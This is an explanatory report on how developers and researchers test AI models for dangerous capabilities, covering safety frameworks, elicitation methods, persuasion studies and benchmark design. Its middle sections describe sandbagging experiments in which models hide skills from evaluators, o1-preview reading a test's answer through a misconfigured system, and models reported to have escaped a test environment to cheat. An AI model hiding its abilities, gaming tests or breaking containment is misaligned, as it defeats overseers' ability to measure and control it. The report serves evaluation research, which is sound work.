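| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | All public models, every three to six months. Sooner if significantly more capable | No threshold | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Frontier models | Listed | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control |

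The table shows what the companies have committed to do, and they may do more. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, although the company's voluntary policy has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic also studies other risks, including risks to elections. Google DeepMind continues to look for further areas of severe risk.

Listing a skill in a safety framework doesn't guarantee that it will be tested well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, points out that the framework contains little about the evaluations themselves, so readers have to look for them in the reports that accompany each model.

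### Why developers limit their testing

Testing every model for everything would be impossible. The Open LLM Leaderboard alone had more than 4,000 entries, so testing each for four risks would have taken over 16,000 evaluations, most of them on slight variants of the same few models. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies needed 10,101 people to test one model. Few small developers could afford such studies, and most of their models would be harmless.

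Frequent testing can also make tests worse. Anthropic (2026) says it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six in 2024 to avoid rushing the work of getting the best performance from its models. OpenAI handles more frequent releases by running automated tests on every covered model and saving slower methods, such as laboratory studies and expert attacks, for cases that need them.

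Training compute is a sensible way to decide which general models deserve the most attention, because most benchmark scores rise together and the strongest models have usually taken the most compute to train. It works poorly only for skills that are weakly correlated with general ability and for models trained for one particular skill.

A short list lets developers prepare for what is on it. They can recruit specialists, write scenarios and agree on a response before there is commercial pressure to release. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra for hacking ability. Within days, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. Reaching such a conclusion quickly would have been much harder if nobody had defined levels for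 the skill.

These arguments support putting most of the effort into large models and a few risks, but not leaving everything else unexamined, since a brief test can come before a full one. A sample framework by METR (2025), based mainly on the EU code, has separate triggers for lighter and full evaluations. A developer could give every model a brief persuasion test and follow up only on surprising scores. As Finch's single-message test showed, the brief test would need a format in which the skill can appear.

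New legislative proposals keep both limits. In June, Anthropic (2026) suggested that American law should cover models capable of posing catastrophic risks, and use developers' revenue and spending to identify the very large ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the proposal's four risks as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development. Judging a model by its capabilities would be better than counting operations, but someone would still have to test a small model to learn what it can do.

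### Documented and possible gaps

The clearest gap is in the testing of specialised biological models. Experts have rated some of these models of high concern, yet few developers report testing them. The largest reported training runs used a tenth of the EU's computation threshold and a hundredth of California's. A model that could only process DNA would fall outside both rules even if it were trained with much more computation. No one has shown that any of these models has been used to make a weapon.

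In the contest with human experts, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that together outperformed elite debaters in typed conversations. Neither company's voluntary framework has a persuasion threshold that would have called for extra safeguards. How much harm this gap allows is unknown, because the same models have had little visible effect outside the laboratory.

The evidence supports a smaller claim about weak general models. The small Llama system was more persuasive than its size would suggest, and it was far below both legal thresholds. But it only matched a version of GPT-4o that anyone could already use, so propagandists would have gained little if an evaluation had missed it. The main difference from GPT-4o is that nobody could have monitored or withdrawn the downloaded part of the system.

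If a generally weak model exceeded every human expert at a dangerous skill, developers and regulators could miss it under current rules because its general scores would be low. No one has found such a model, but developers rarely run the tests that would find one, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that none exists.

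## Getting a model to show what it can do

A model may not show a skill even when evaluators test for it. In September 2024, OpenAI tested whether its models could run errands for a biology laboratory, such as ordering DNA from a supplier's website. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, o1-mini failed at this until the testers gave it a web-browsing program from another company, and then it succeeded in all ten attempts. With the same program, the related model o1-preview went from 100% to 0% success at another errand, downloading a published genome. An evaluator who used only one set-up would have wrongly concluded that one of the models lacked a skill.

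### Why a score is only a lower bound

Barnett and Thiergart point out that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Evaluators usually try several methods and report the best result, so trying another method can raise the reported score but never lower it.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, concludes that a claim about a model's ability means little without a description of the elicitation behind it, and treats such a claim as a statement about one test configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish each score as a lower bound, along with the test conditions.

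A score is a lower bound on a model's skill only if the model used that skill to earn it. In one of OpenAI's hacking challenges, the computer that o1-preview was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the test system and used it to read the answer. That took some ingenuity, but not the skill the challenge was designed to measure.

### Six methods, from cheap to expensive

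The easiest method is to change the prompt. This can reveal a skill that the model uses only when told which approach to take. In the British persuasion experiments, models did better when told to argue with facts than when simply told to be persuasive. But the effects of prompts are hard to interpret. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), evaluators tried a range of prompts, including Bible verses, and found that irrelevant text sometimes raised a model's score as much as sensible advice did.

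Evaluators can also put a few worked examples in the prompt. These help when the model can do the task but misunderstands the format or what counts as a good answer.

A third method is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. This helps most with skills that require many steps, each depending on earlier ones, such as planning a computer intrusion. It may do little for persuasion. When OpenAI asked people to compare short political messages, those written by the reasoning model o1 won only 47.1% of comparisons with those by GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. This is only weak evidence, because the two models also differ in other ways.

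Tools reveal skills that a model can't exercise through text alone, as the browsing program did for o1-mini. Someone has to build the tools and connect them properly, and a poorly connected tool can make a model seem to lack a skill it has.

The fifth method is to sample many answers and select the best, which can reveal a skill that the model shows only occasionally. When success is easy to check, as in most hacking challenges, the chance of finding a successful answer is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. For a model that succeeds 10% of the time, that chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, in ten independent attempts.

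When nobody can check success directly, the gain depends on how well the selector's ratings match true quality, as it did when a reward model chose among the small Llama's 12 replies. Suppose Finch, the invented sales model, writes single messages that score 31 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A perfect selector choosing among 12 messages would raise the average by about 1.6 standard deviations, to 47. A selector whose ratings correlate at 0.5 with true quality would raise it by half as much, to 39, and would reach only 44 with 100 messages to choose from. These scores are all far below the 85 that Finch would score in a long conversation, because sampling more single messages doesn't produce a conversation.

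Fine-tuning takes the most effort and can reveal the most, including skills that a model refuses to use or almost never shows. It can also teach the model new skills, but this matters little if anyone can download the model and do the same training, as with Evo 2. A bigger problem is that a model can learn to score well without learning the skill being tested. Taylor and colleagues raised several models' results at noughts and crosses to nearly 100% by training them on one winning game. The opponent always played the same way, so a model only had to repeat the moves from that game.

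### Models that hide a known skill

Normally, evaluators can't tell how much ability they have failed to bring out. Researchers get round this by training a model to hide a skill that they know it has:

1. They choose a model that is good at some task.
2. They train it to perform like a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password.
3. Evaluators without the password try to bring out the skill.
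4. The researchers compare the evaluators' result with the score the model gets when it sees the password.

The share of the hidden skill that the evaluators recover is (E − L) / (U − L), where L is the locked score, U the unlocked score and E the score after elicitation. If a model scores 20% when locked and 65% when unlocked, and elicitation raises the locked score to 56%, the evaluators have recovered 36 of the 45 missing points, or 80%.

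Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, reported that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the whole hidden skill. Training on one hidden skill could also unlock others that had different passwords. They warned that the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for instance because the model is better at the task than any human.

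Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, made the test harder by turning it into a contest. One team prepared five models, two of which hid skills. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. The other three did not hide skills, though two had odd behaviors meant to mislead the evaluators.

The evaluators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly and wrote that Cedar was the only one they were confident should be deployed. They then had another 80 hours and could also train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer exposed Cedar, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

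Oak shows how training on other tasks can fail to reveal a narrow skill. The evaluators trained it on reasoning and programming tasks, saw no improvement at hacking, and concluded that it was honest. They ran out of time before they could train it on a hacking example. When the researchers later did so, Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so the training brought out or taught far more than the model was hiding.

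Fine-tuning also improved some honest models. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the evaluators wrongly suspected it of hiding its ability. Bringing out a hidden skill was therefore easier than proving that a model had been hiding it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the tasks being tested, whether or not they suspect anything.

### Deliberate underperformance

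Researchers call deliberate underperformance in a test "sandbagging". When a model underperforms unintentionally, a better elicitation method will usually fix the problem, but a sandbagging model may deliberately underperform under the new method too.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that a model can defeat reinforcement learning by hiding a skill. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters to hide its programming ability when it saw signs of a safety test. It passed about 65% of test cases normally and 20% when hiding its ability. Reinforcement learning barely raised the lower figure in the most thoroughly trained version. If a model never tries a good approach, the training has no success to reward. The same problem could arise with an honest model that has a skill but never happens to use it.

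Fine-tuning on correct answers worked much better. It restored the model's programming score in about 100 training steps, using answers from a model with only four billion parameters. The researchers had selected good answers, but the result suggests that the source of the answers does not always have to be as capable as the model being tested. That makes the worry raised by Greenblatt and colleagues less serious for tasks where someone can recognise a good answer.

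Two other experiments changed models' internal activity. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found internal quantities that differed between honest and locked behaviour, then set them to their honest values. This recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden skill in eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, about as much as fine-tuning did. The method needed as few as two to five pairs of examples. An adjustment derived from school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects, so evaluators may not always need dangerous examples.

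Le and colleagues' method recovered only 44% of the skill on one model that other researchers had locked, and it failed completely on a different kind of lock. It also requires an example of the model performing honestly, and an evaluator who has never seen the skill has no such example to copy.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switched off some attention heads, the components that pass information between words. In four open models instructed to answer wrongly, this restored part of the suppressed performance. It worked better than switching off random heads in all 16 comparisons, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly. This method, too, chooses the heads by comparing honest and dishonest behaviour.

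These successes may not carry over to models that hide skills more effectively. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that hidden skills were easy to elicit from most earlier models built to hide them, and made a model that resisted their elicitation methods better. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that behavioural tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, because a model that has the ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it.

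Most of the models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, so the results apply directly to models well below the frontier, unlike much research on dangerous capabilities. But researchers had trained or instructed the models to hide their skills, so the experiments don't show that a weak model would decide to do this by itself. Jang and colleagues found that some frontier models reason about holding back when they know enough about their training, though that is far from doing it successfully. For a model like Finch, a badly chosen test is a more likely problem than deliberate deception, though a dishonest developer could train a small model to fail safety tests.

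### GPT-4o on Reddit

The original documents show that two persuasion results for GPT-4o are much less directly comparable than they seem. The model reached the 78th percentile of human persuaders in OpenAI's test, and reportedly reached the 98th in a covert experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich. Linch cites the difference as a sign that typical experiments fail to bring out all of a model's persuasive ability.

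Both studies used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. OpenAI collected old posts and persuasive human replies, had its models write their own replies, and paid people to rate all the replies from 1 to 5.

The Zurich researchers posted AI replies on the live forum from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling its users. Their university's ethics committee had approved the study, but The Decoder describes it as unauthorised. The Decoder also reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. Some accounts had invented personal histories, such as working as a trauma counsellor.

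*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes three versions of the system. Each version wrote 16 candidate replies to every post, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament.

| Version | Models | Posts where the reply won a delta | Percentile, all users | Percentile, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | 17% | 98th | 96th |
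| Personalised | The same three | 18% | 99th | 98th |
| Community style | GPT-4o fine-tuned on winning replies | 9% | 88th | 75th |

The 98th percentile result therefore came from a combination of three companies' models. The only version that used GPT-4o alone reached the 88th. OpenAI's own figure also changed when the December edition of its *o1 system card* (2024) put a newer GPT-4o between 80% and 90% on the same test. Most or all of the gap disappears if we compare results for GPT-4o alone.

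The two percentiles also measure different things. OpenAI's percentile is the chance that raters score a random AI reply above a random human one. The Reddit figure is the share of users whose average success rate was lower than the AI's. A persuader can look much better on the second measure because people's averages vary less than individual replies do.

Suppose the quality of individual replies has a standard deviation of 1 for both humans and the AI. If the AI has a 78% chance of beating a random human reply, its average quality is about 1.09 higher. If users' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the AI is 2.18 standard deviations above the typical user, at roughly the 98.5th percentile. The whole gap could therefore appear with no difference in persuasiveness. The effect is real, although the 0.5 is invented and deltas are too rare to follow a normal distribution closely.

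Several other differences could have widened or narrowed the gap:

- OpenAI compared its models with human replies that it describes as persuasive. The Reddit comparison covered the ordinary comments of users who had posted at least 30 in the previous year, and only about 3% of human comments won a delta.
- OpenAI's raters judged arguments about other people's opinions, while the Reddit users decided whether to change their own.
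- The Zurich researchers left out posts that their authors or others later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478. This would distort the result if the AI did unusually well or badly on the deleted posts.
- The AI accounts posted more comments than there were posts, so they evidently continued some conversations, whereas OpenAI's raters saw single replies.

Elicitation probably contributed. OpenAI reports no step in which it selected the best of several candidates, and the invented identities may have made the AI's arguments more convincing. But the Reddit experiment changed too much at once to show how much elicitation contributed. The experiment also gives a reason for caution about fine-tuning. The version trained on successful human replies won about half as many deltas as the versions without that training, perhaps because it learned to write like people who were less persuasive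 than the original models. That version also used fewer models, so the training may not explain the difference.

### Whether developers try hard enough

Critics have found clearer signs of weak elicitation in developers' reports. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman gives three examples, which he says he cherry-picked because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis:

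- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the success rate on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after it gave the model credit for several attempts.
- Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6.

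Some points favor the developers. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman accepts Meta's conclusion that its model did not have dangerous hacking skills, though poor elicitation made the argument for it a bad one. One reader replied that tests also overstate models' abilities, since they rarely require the long memory and continuous learning that real work does. On this view, a developer can reasonably require very high scores before it calls a model dangerous. That may be fair for a long cyberattack, but a single persuasive conversation requires much less memory.

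Developers also promise to test their models more thoroughly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework in which the developer commits to using fine-tuning, tools and teams of cooperating models, with resources that match those of likely attackers. The review scores this part of the framework at 75% and recommends adding details, such as how much computing power the developer would spend on fine-tuning.

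Practice seems to have lagged furthest behind in fine-tuning. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, and that there was little evidence it had followed through. A reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because users keep building better tools for it. The author agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions already and don't seem to test those either. Jang and colleagues report that leading developers now use reinforcement learning to look for dangerous capabilities before release.

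Outside evaluators could make up for some of these weaknesses if they had enough time. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some of them had only days to study a model before its release, instead of the weeks they once had. They often shared one access point with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Harder tests also cost more. One company wanted to test models on unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

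A short deadline can make evaluators miss what a model can do. In the second phase of the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, the evaluators had an average of 16 person-hours, or two working days, per model. One more training run would probably have exposed Oak.

### Why isolated skills are easiest to miss

Evaluators put most of their effort into skills they expect to find. They have practice networks, suitable tools and expert solutions to train the model on when they test for hacking, but may have only a single, quickly written prompt for an unexpected skill. A model that is equally good at both will seem better at hacking.

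This can hide an isolated skill because models can need different kinds of elicitation. If it lowered every model's score on the neglected skill equally, the model with the isolated skill would still stand out. But Finch is much more persuasive in a long conversation than in a single message, while similar models are about equally poor at both. A test based on single messages would therefore hide the difference that the evaluators needed to see.

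The most powerful method also depends most on knowing which skill to look for. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, so training it on almost any of them improved the others. Oak showed its hidden skill only in response to a hacking example. Its evaluators knew that hacking was a possible skill, but they would not have known to look for one missing from their test list.

Expectations also affect which results evaluators question. One of the honest models in the contest, Yew, was a copy of a small Llama with extra layers that only made it look larger. The evaluators expected more from a model of that size and were 95% confident that it was hiding something. Evaluators can make the opposite mistake and miss an isolated skill in a weak model, because they expect a low score and see no reason to try another method.

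A small open-weight model is easier to study than a frontier model. An evaluator can download it, run it without usage limits and fine-tune it cheaply on a few demonstrations, though someone first has to decide what the demonstrations should show.

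## Designing a test for a single skill

After deciding which skill to look for, an evaluator makes many of the choices that shape the result before running the model. For example, Finch, the invented sales model, shows its talent only in long conversations, so a careless test would miss it.

### Starting from the harm

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a gate to represent the point at which a particular person or group becomes able to cause a particular harm. The rungs of a ladder represent the attacker's resources, which may include money, expertise, materials or an audience. A model is dangerous to the extent that it supplies resources the attacker lacks, so the same model can be useless to one attacker and decisive for another.

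Suppose a fraudster has a list of phone numbers and a bank account but is bad at persuading people to pay. A test of whether Finch provides that skill should measure payments rather than opinions about carbon emissions. A criminal gang with trained callers already has the skill, and Finch would mainly let it hold more conversations at once. A test for the gang would compare the cost of each successful fraud with and without Finch.

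Evaluators might avoid risking participants' real savings by giving each person £20, having Finch recommend a worthless investment, and refunding whatever the person puts in. Participants would be parting with money they had only just received, as in the Save the Children experiment, so the result would still need careful interpretation. CSIS also recommends recording which obstacles remain after the model has helped. Finch's user, for example, would still need people to reply and banks to let the payments through.

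### Separating the skill from general ability

A high persuasion score may only mean that a model is good at most things. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises experiments on nine controversial topics in which models with greater general capability were much better at changing people's minds. To find an isolated skill, the evaluator has to compare the model's score with those of several others with about the same general index.

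Evaluators can also reduce the task's dependence on other skills. For example, they could give every model the same sheet of facts about the investment, so that a model with poor general knowledge isn't at a disadvantage. But much of frontier models' persuasiveness seems to come from supplying facts, so a shared fact sheet could remove part of the skill the evaluators want to measure. Running the test with and without the sheet would show how much of Finch's lead comes from knowing or inventing more facts.

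### Baselines, controls and effort

The right human baseline depends on the decision the test will inform. Testing ordinary adults shows roughly what the fraudster could manage without Finch, and testing professional salespeople shows what the fraudster could hire. Only a comparison with the best salespeople available can show that Finch is superhuman. The salespeople also need time to prepare and a reason to try hard, as the debaters had in the contest with frontier models.

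A control group is necessary because people's answers change even when nobody tries to persuade them. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), control participants rated one claim, such as that social media make people stupid, while discussing an unrelated one, such as that dogs are better than cats. In the Finch test, the control group would chat about pets and then receive the same investment offer. If 12% of them invested and 30% of Finch's group did, Finch's effect would be 18 percentage points.

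Evaluators should also fix the elicitation effort beforehand: the number of prompts to try, the tools, the length of the conversation and any extra training. Otherwise one model may look the most persuasive only because evaluators worked hardest on it. If they try ten prompts and keep the best, they should measure that prompt's effect again on new participants, because luck probably raised its first score.

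Testing some skills can itself do harm. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in a hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Evaluators who bring out a model's full hacking ability therefore need containment that can withstand it.

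### Agreeing what the result will mean

A post from the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that people accept the result of a dangerous capability test only when the model fails, in which case they treat it as safe. If the model passes, someone points out that the test was easier than causing the real harm, and the evaluators build a harder one. The post gives the example of an OpenAI study that treated expert scores of at least 8 out of 10 on written answers as a sign of increased concern. OpenAI acknowledged that this threshold was fairly arbitrary.

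Agreeing on the number beforehand doesn't make it less arbitrary, but it stops a developer from moving it after an unwelcome result. For Finch, the agreement might be:

- If the test rules out a lead of more than 3 points over similar models, the developer releases Finch normally.
- If it doesn't, the evaluators repeat the test with new participants.
- If the repeat confirms the lead, or Finch matches the professional salespeople in either test, the developer restricts access until it has safeguards against fraud.

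The first rule requires the test to be large enough to rule out a 3-point lead, so a small test that found no significant difference would not satisfy it.

### How many people a persuasion test needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare the average opinions of two groups after talking to two different models. The number of people needed in each group, or arm, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

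Here d is the true difference the evaluator wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of participants' ratings, assumed to be 20 points. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d. For a 3-point difference, n is 2 × 7.85 × 400 / 9, or about 700.

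Because d is squared, detecting a difference a third as large takes nine times as many people. The table is based on a cost of £4 per participant, which is 20 minutes at £12 an hour. The last two columns are for 20 models that share one control group.

| Difference to detect | People per arm | Cost of two arms | People for 20 models | Cost for 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pp | 250 | £2,000 | 5,250 | £21,000 |
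| 3 pp | 700 | £5,600 | 14,700 | £58,800 |
| 2 pp | 1,600 | £12,800 | 33,600 | £134,400 |
| 1 pp | 6,300 | £50,400 | 132,300 | £529,200 |

With 700 people per arm, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.1 points either way. If Finch and the similar models did equally well, the developer could rule out a 3-point lead. The British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used 76,977 conversations for 19 models, or about 4,000 per model. On the same assumptions, that is enough to detect a difference of about 1.25 points between two models.

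These costs are small for a company that trains frontier models, but they add up quickly for anyone who wants to test many weak ones. Testing all 4,000 or so entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard with 700 people each would take 2.8 million participants and cost about £11 million. Testing many models also produces false alarms, because at the 5% level about 2.5% of models with no special skill (100 out of 4,000) will look significantly more persuasive than expected. Lowering that risk takes more participants. The usual correction for 20 comparisons raises the number needed per arm for a 3-point difference from 700 to about 1,330.

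A dangerous isolated skill should give a model a large lead, so an evaluator could screen each model with 250 people, which is enough to detect a lead of 5 points, and retest only the models that stand out. Asking participants for their opinion before the conversation also reduces the number of people needed. If initial and final ratings have a correlation of r, adjusting for the initial rating multiplies the required number by 1 − r². At r = 0.7, it falls from 700 to about 360.

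Testing people can cost more than testing models. To compare Finch with one star salesperson at the same precision, the evaluator would need about 700 conversations by that person. At 14 minutes each, the median in the contest with debaters, those conversations would take about 163 hours of typing. Evaluators therefore usually compare a model with a group's average, which is cheaper but doesn't prove that the model beats the best human. Reusing a human baseline also saves money, but only if the topics, participants and questions stay the same.

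### Measuring ability beyond the human range

Tests that compare a model with human experts can show that it has overtaken them, but not always by how much. Manheim uses chess as an example in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. In 1970, grandmasters could have judged a chess program by grading its moves. By the late 1990s this would no longer have worked, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won.

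Chess programmers avoided the problem by having programs play each other and turning the results into Elo ratings. The rules determine who wins, so nobody has to understand why a move was good. The scale also has no upper limit, since a new program that beats the current champion can earn a higher rating.

Evaluators can also measure skill beyond the human range by using tasks with checkable answers. A computer can verify a mathematical proof that no human could have found, and evaluators can check whether a hacking attempt got into the system. But they can run out of hard tasks, as happened with several of the hacking benchmarks used to test Claude Mythos Preview.

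Some social skills have checkable results too. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's research, describes deception games in which 16,000 people talked to AI systems. The participants had an incentive to keep information secret if they thought their partner was an AI. The speaker reports that the systems were superhuman at extracting it. Evaluators can score this test by whether the participant revealed the secret, without judging how skilful the conversation was.

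A handicap can also measure how far ahead the stronger side is. Chess players give a weaker opponent extra time or an extra piece, and the size of the advantage needed for an even game indicates the gap in skill. The frontier models tied with coached debaters when researchers limited the models' speed and message length. If a later model had to be limited to 30 words rather than 55 to produce a tie, that would be a sign of progress. But a handicap measures the lead only in terms of the resource it takes away, so limiting message length would be a poor way to measure a model that persuades people by choosing the right moment to ask for money.

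All of these methods need a reliable way to determine the result when the players are better than any human. Skills that people judge by opinion, such as giving medical advice or planning research, lack one. If two models propose treatments that no doctor fully understands, a contest between them measures which proposal appeals more to the doctor judging it. Harder questions don't help, because nobody knows the answers. Adding a handicap until the judge has no preference shows only that the judge can't tell the two apart. Manheim gives the example of a model that detects a cancer no human can see on the scan. Graders would mark the diagnosis as an error, so the model's score would fall as its diagnoses improved.

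Persuasion is easier to measure than these skills because the listener's change of mind is the result itself, and people can be persuaded without recognising good persuasion. If evaluators instead ask raters how convincing a message is, as OpenAI did with the ChangeMyView replies, they are measuring opinions about quality. Opinion scales also limit how much change a test can record. Someone who starts at 85 out of 100 can rise by only 15 points, so a test of very persuasive models should use participants who begin well away from the position the model will defend.

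### Following the path to harm

CSIS's method starts from the harm and, unlike most benchmarks, tests what a particular person can achieve with the model. The biological evidence shows why the choice of stage matters. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with the model would have too. But AI had no significant effect in the laboratory trial of 153 people, so an evaluation that stopped at written plans would have overstated how close novices were to being able to cause harm.

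The method's main weakness is the number of tests it requires. CSIS calls for separate comparisons for novices, experts, organisations and states, and each harm has its own gate. Evaluators also have to think of a path to harm before they can test for it.

Planned Obsolescence instead starts by asking what result would be alarming enough to justify very costly precautions. Its proposed "gold standard" is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each would get $50,000, three months and something like a garage laboratory. Half would have an AI mentor, and the other half would have only the internet.

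Results from easier tests support the argument. According to the post, language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The author warned that models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026 while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on. CSIS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that frontier models had passed expert baselines on various biology and chemistry tests. People still disagree about how dangerous those models are.

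The gold standard is expensive enough that cost is a serious obstacle. Suppose 1% of the internet group would succeed and the evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5%. They would need roughly 280 people per group, and the $50,000 grants alone would come to $28 million. By the time the trial ended, the developer might have released a newer model. Evaluators are unlikely to spend that much on a generally weak model without strong evidence that it is dangerous, so this test is better suited to confirming a danger than to finding one. A similar test of persuasion would be much cheaper because participants don't need a laboratory, but the stakes would have to be high enough for a result to convince sceptics.

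### Several danger scores for one model

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, propose giving each model a profile of separate danger scores measured under one procedure. In their main study they tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology:

- **Knowledge** comes from 3,773 multiple-choice questions.
- **Defence** is how well the system holds out when an automated attacker asks for harmful help over five rounds, changing its approach after each reply.
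- **Harm** comes from 200 open questions. It combines how often the system gives no answer with how detailed and usable its answers are.

Jin and colleagues multiply the share of questions answered by the average severity of the answers to get "expected harm". GPT-5.5 answered 88% of the questions, and its answers had an average severity of 72.8 out of 100, so its expected harm is 64.1.

| Model | Chemistry questions correct | Defence | Questions not answered | Severity of answers | Expected harm |
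|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 65.3 | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 96.3 | 12% | 72.8 | 64.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 99.6 | 18% | 78.0 | 63.9 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the weakest of the four in knowledge, had the highest expected harm because it answered everything. This is a good reason to include weak models in safety tests. A profile also shows differences that a single score would hide. For example, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3 had almost the same knowledge, but their defence scores were 30 points apart.

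The severity scores are less convincing. Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which got fewer than half of the chemistry questions right, wrote answers almost as usable as those of the best models. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and may have mistaken fluent procedures for correct ones. Three human experts who graded a sample gave harm scores that were on average 18.4 points lower than GPT-4o-mini's. The experts and GPT-4o-mini ranked the answers in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.63, so Jin and colleagues use the scores only to rank models.

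The correlations between knowledge, defence and severity ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With only twelve models, these figures are very uncertain, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

FUSE's scores also mix ability with safeguards. Three Claude models returned nothing in 68 to 79% of turns in the defence test, probably because a separate filter blocked the exchange, so their defence scores partly measure the filter. Other researchers can add new subjects, but someone has to write the questions, attack scenarios and scoring rules for each one. Only 304 of the 3,773 knowledge questions were specific to hazards. The rest tested ordinary science, which a good general model should know.

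### Rating what each task demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", deals more directly with the problem of separating one skill from the rest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate tasks before they rate models:

1. They define 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of different fields, and understanding other people's minds. Each runs from 0 to "5 or above".
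2. A language model rates how much of each ability a question demands. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone has moved might score 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.
3. They give a model 16,108 rated questions and see how its success falls as each demand rises. This produces an ability level on every scale.
4. They predict the model's success on a new question by comparing its abilities with the question's demands.

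Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail, because the task requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. If it keeps succeeding at such tasks, it either has a skill that the scales don't cover or has seen the answers.

An evaluator could use this to look for isolated skills. ADeLe's demand ratings stay the same when new models appear, whereas Epoch's index depends on which models and benchmarks go into it. *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, by the method's developers, also argues that statistical methods such as factor analysis can't find an ability that every model in the sample shares or lacks, because it doesn't vary.

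The evidence for the predictions is fairly strong. On tasks it had not seen, the prediction program scored 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the smallest Llama tested, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program generally made worse predictions for small models, so it is less useful for finding an unexpected skill in one.

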